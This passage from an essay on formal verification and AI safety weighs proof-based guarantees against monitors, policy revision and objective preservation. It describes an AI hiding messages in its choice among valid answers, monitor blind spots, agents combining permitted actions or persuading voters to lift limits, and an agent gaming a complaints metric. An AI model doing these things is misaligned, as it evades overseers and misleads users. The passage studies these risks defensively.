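DNA synthesis shows how much depends on which safety claim one chooses to prove. Dickson doubts that anyone will build a provably safe synthesiser. Ammann replies that ruling out a virus doesn't require simulating a whole human body. One could model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any combination might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would miss a virus that kills crops. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals to model biology in this way would need something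 like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro defends a much smaller claim. A biosafety board would list the safe DNA sequences, and the machine would provably make only those. Such a proof needs no theory of infection. It resembles the proof of the spending limit, with the list as its policy. The board remains responsible for any mistakes in the list. Even a correct list may not be enough, because someone could order two harmless fragments and join them afterwards.

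### Harm from permitted actions

An agent can also do harm through a series of actions that its policy allows individually. An agent in L3M, for example, could read a key and then publish it. In Omohundro's example, someone who controls many self-driving cars could use them together to block roads, even if each car obeyed every rule about its speed and its distance from other cars. The aim could be to cause disruption or to extort money.

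The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The policy permits each of several actions.
2. Together, these actions cause harm.
3. The acceptance check considers only whether each action is permitted.
4. Therefore, the check can approve a harmful combination.

The third premise is often avoidable. Suppose a policy allows payments of at most 20 units each. Ten payments of 20 units total 200, and all ten would pass if checked separately. The limit of 100 on the total prevents this because it applies to the whole series. The rule against sending data after reading a file works the same way. For the vehicles, Omohundro calls for safety analyses that combine several levels, so that a rule could, for example, limit how many cars may stop on the same road.

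Agents can also submit a complete plan. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) cites incidents in which agents leaked data or made unauthorised purchases, and proposes that a solver check each agent's plan against formal business rules before the plan runs. A rule can then apply to a combination of steps that would look harmless separately. If a plan depends on what the agent learns while carrying it out, the check must cover every branch or run again when the plan changes.

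Combinations that involve several owners are harder to exclude. If ten companies each certify an agent with a spending limit of 100 units, the agents can together spend 1,000 on something that none of them could buy alone, and no single consumer sees all the payments. The companies could agree on a limit for their combined spending, but they would have to share a counter and trust one another's reports.

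In some cases, even a complete record of an agent's actions does not determine whether it did harm. Suppose an agent truthfully tells a neighbourhood group that its user is away until Friday. The message is helpful if a neighbour reads it and waters the plants, but harmful if a burglar reads it and breaks in. A policy that covers only the agent's actions must allow the message in both cases or forbid it in both. To distinguish them, the policy would need a model of who reads the group, which brings back all the difficulties with world models.

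A related worry is that a powerful AI might hide a dangerous message in a correct solution. As a partial answer, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. Suppose an agent has to find a hotel for under 100 units, and eight hotels qualify. Its choice among the eight can carry three bits of hidden information. If the request is instead for the cheapest hotel, with ties settled alphabetically, only one answer is correct. The agent can give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Requiring such a proof works for questions with a single right answer, but not for a request to write a friendly letter.

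### Narrow rules, monitors and revisions

Since nobody can formalise all harm, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that partial results are useful in their own right. Their examples include secure login systems, hardware that works only in certain places, and remote switches for turning a system off. The spending limit is also a partial result. It may not stop the agent from persuading a colleague to pay, but it stops every direct overspend, whatever led the agent to attempt it.

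Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he objects that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when asked whether their approach is feasible, and powerful general AI when asked why it matters. He also calls the approach "vaporware", which another reader thought unfair because the paper was less than a year old. Keel and L3M have since shown that narrow guarantees work for real software, but neither models people or physical effects, so his first objection still applies to the larger claims.

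A proof that an agent follows a narrow rule can do damage if people rely on it too much. A company that would give an uncertified agent 100 units might give a certified one 10,000 and stop reading its messages. The proof would justify trusting the agent to stay within its limit, but not trusting what it writes to people.

For assumptions about the world, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system as it runs and disabling it if the world model seems to be wrong. The developers of the payment program, with its allowance for fees, might use these monitors:

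| Assumption | Possible monitor | What the monitor would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else spends from the account | Compare the counter with the bank statement | Money that has gone since the last statement |
| The fee is at most 3 units | Read the fee on each receipt | The first excessive fee, which it sees only after the payment |
| The processor follows its description | Run each calculation on two processors and compare | A design fault that both processors share |
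| The invoice comes from a real hotel | Ask the user to confirm it | A forgery good enough to deceive the user |

Stopping a system can itself be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller can't just switch off on the road, so a trustworthy backup has to bring the car to a safe state. Ammann describes a design with an advanced controller and a simple baseline controller. The advanced controller stays in charge only while the baseline could still restore safety after the next two steps, so the verifier only has to look a short way ahead. The design suits a power grid better than a payment system, because a backup controller can't recover money from a fraudster.

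Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is too strong, because a real guarantee can depend on conditions that a monitor checks. But a monitor is needed only if those conditions may fail, and it can check only assumptions that someone has listed and whose violation leaves a detectable trace.

Policies can also change when people discover a mistake. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "meta-contracts", formal rules for creating and updating other rules. A meta-contract might specify a voting procedure, for example, and a program could provably apply the new rule only after a valid vote. The proof would show that enough people had voted for the change, but not that they had good reasons. An agent that wanted a limit of 1,000 units could try to persuade the voters to approve it without violating the procedure.

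Revising the policy also removes a premise of the induction over versions, that the policy stays fixed. After each revision, the consumer has to recheck the agent's current version against the new policy, because the old proofs are about the old one. Often people will discover a mistake in the policy only because the agent has already done some harm.

### Keeping an objective and choosing the right one

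*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* suggests using formal verification to keep every revision of a self-improving system consistent with its early requirements. Could this certify that an agent's good values survive its modifications? If the agent's objective is a formula U stored in a file, the first step, preserving the formula, is easy. The agent proves that each modification leaves the file unchanged, and by induction the file still contains U after a thousand modifications.

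The agent might still stop pursuing U, for example because the new version never reads the file. If ordinary code makes the agent's decisions, the agent can prove that this code always picks the option with the highest value under U. There is usually no formal statement to prove when the decisions come from learned weights.

A modification can also change what U measures without changing its formula. Suppose U rewards the agent for having few entries in a table of customer complaints, and a modification stores new complaints in a different table. The agent then gets a perfect score while customers complain as much as ever. To exclude this, the policy would have to state how the table relates to the complaints customers actually make, and the proof would depend on that assumption about the world.

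Even if the agent keeps U, pursues it and understands it in the same way, U may have been wrong from the start. The induction works whether the objective is good or bad. If the designers of the robot vacuum cleaner had proved that every new version kept the original goal, every version would have emptied its dirt onto the floor to clean it up again.

Proving that U is good would require a formal definition of goodness, G. An agent could then prove that U satisfies G, but the developers would still have to ask whether G captured what they meant. A further formula for judging G would raise the same question. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the highest meta-contract might encode basic human values. A checker could check other contracts against that formula, but people would have to judge whether it expressed their values.

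The developers could instead let the agent learn U from people's behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data from most sources doesn't determine a single reward function. For example, if the cheapest flight has always been the direct one, a traveller's bookings don't show whether she cares about price or about avoiding a change of planes. An agent that learned the wrong preference would book the same flights as she would until an airline introduced a cheaper flight with two stops. A proof that the agent had preserved its objective would still hold when it then booked the wrong flight.

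An objective that might be wrong should also be open to correction, but a policy that forbids every change to U would block the developers' repairs too. The developers could instead require particular people to sign each change, and an agent could prove that its modifications follow this rule. The proof would show who had approved the new objective, but not whether it was better than the old one.

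Proofs are more useful for showing that an objective is wrong. If U counts only completed purchases, a short proof shows that it ranks paying a fraudster for a fake hotel room above refusing to pay. Developers can then reject U before installing it. If U passes a hundred such tests, developers have better reason to trust it, but the tests cover only consequences that somebody thought to check.
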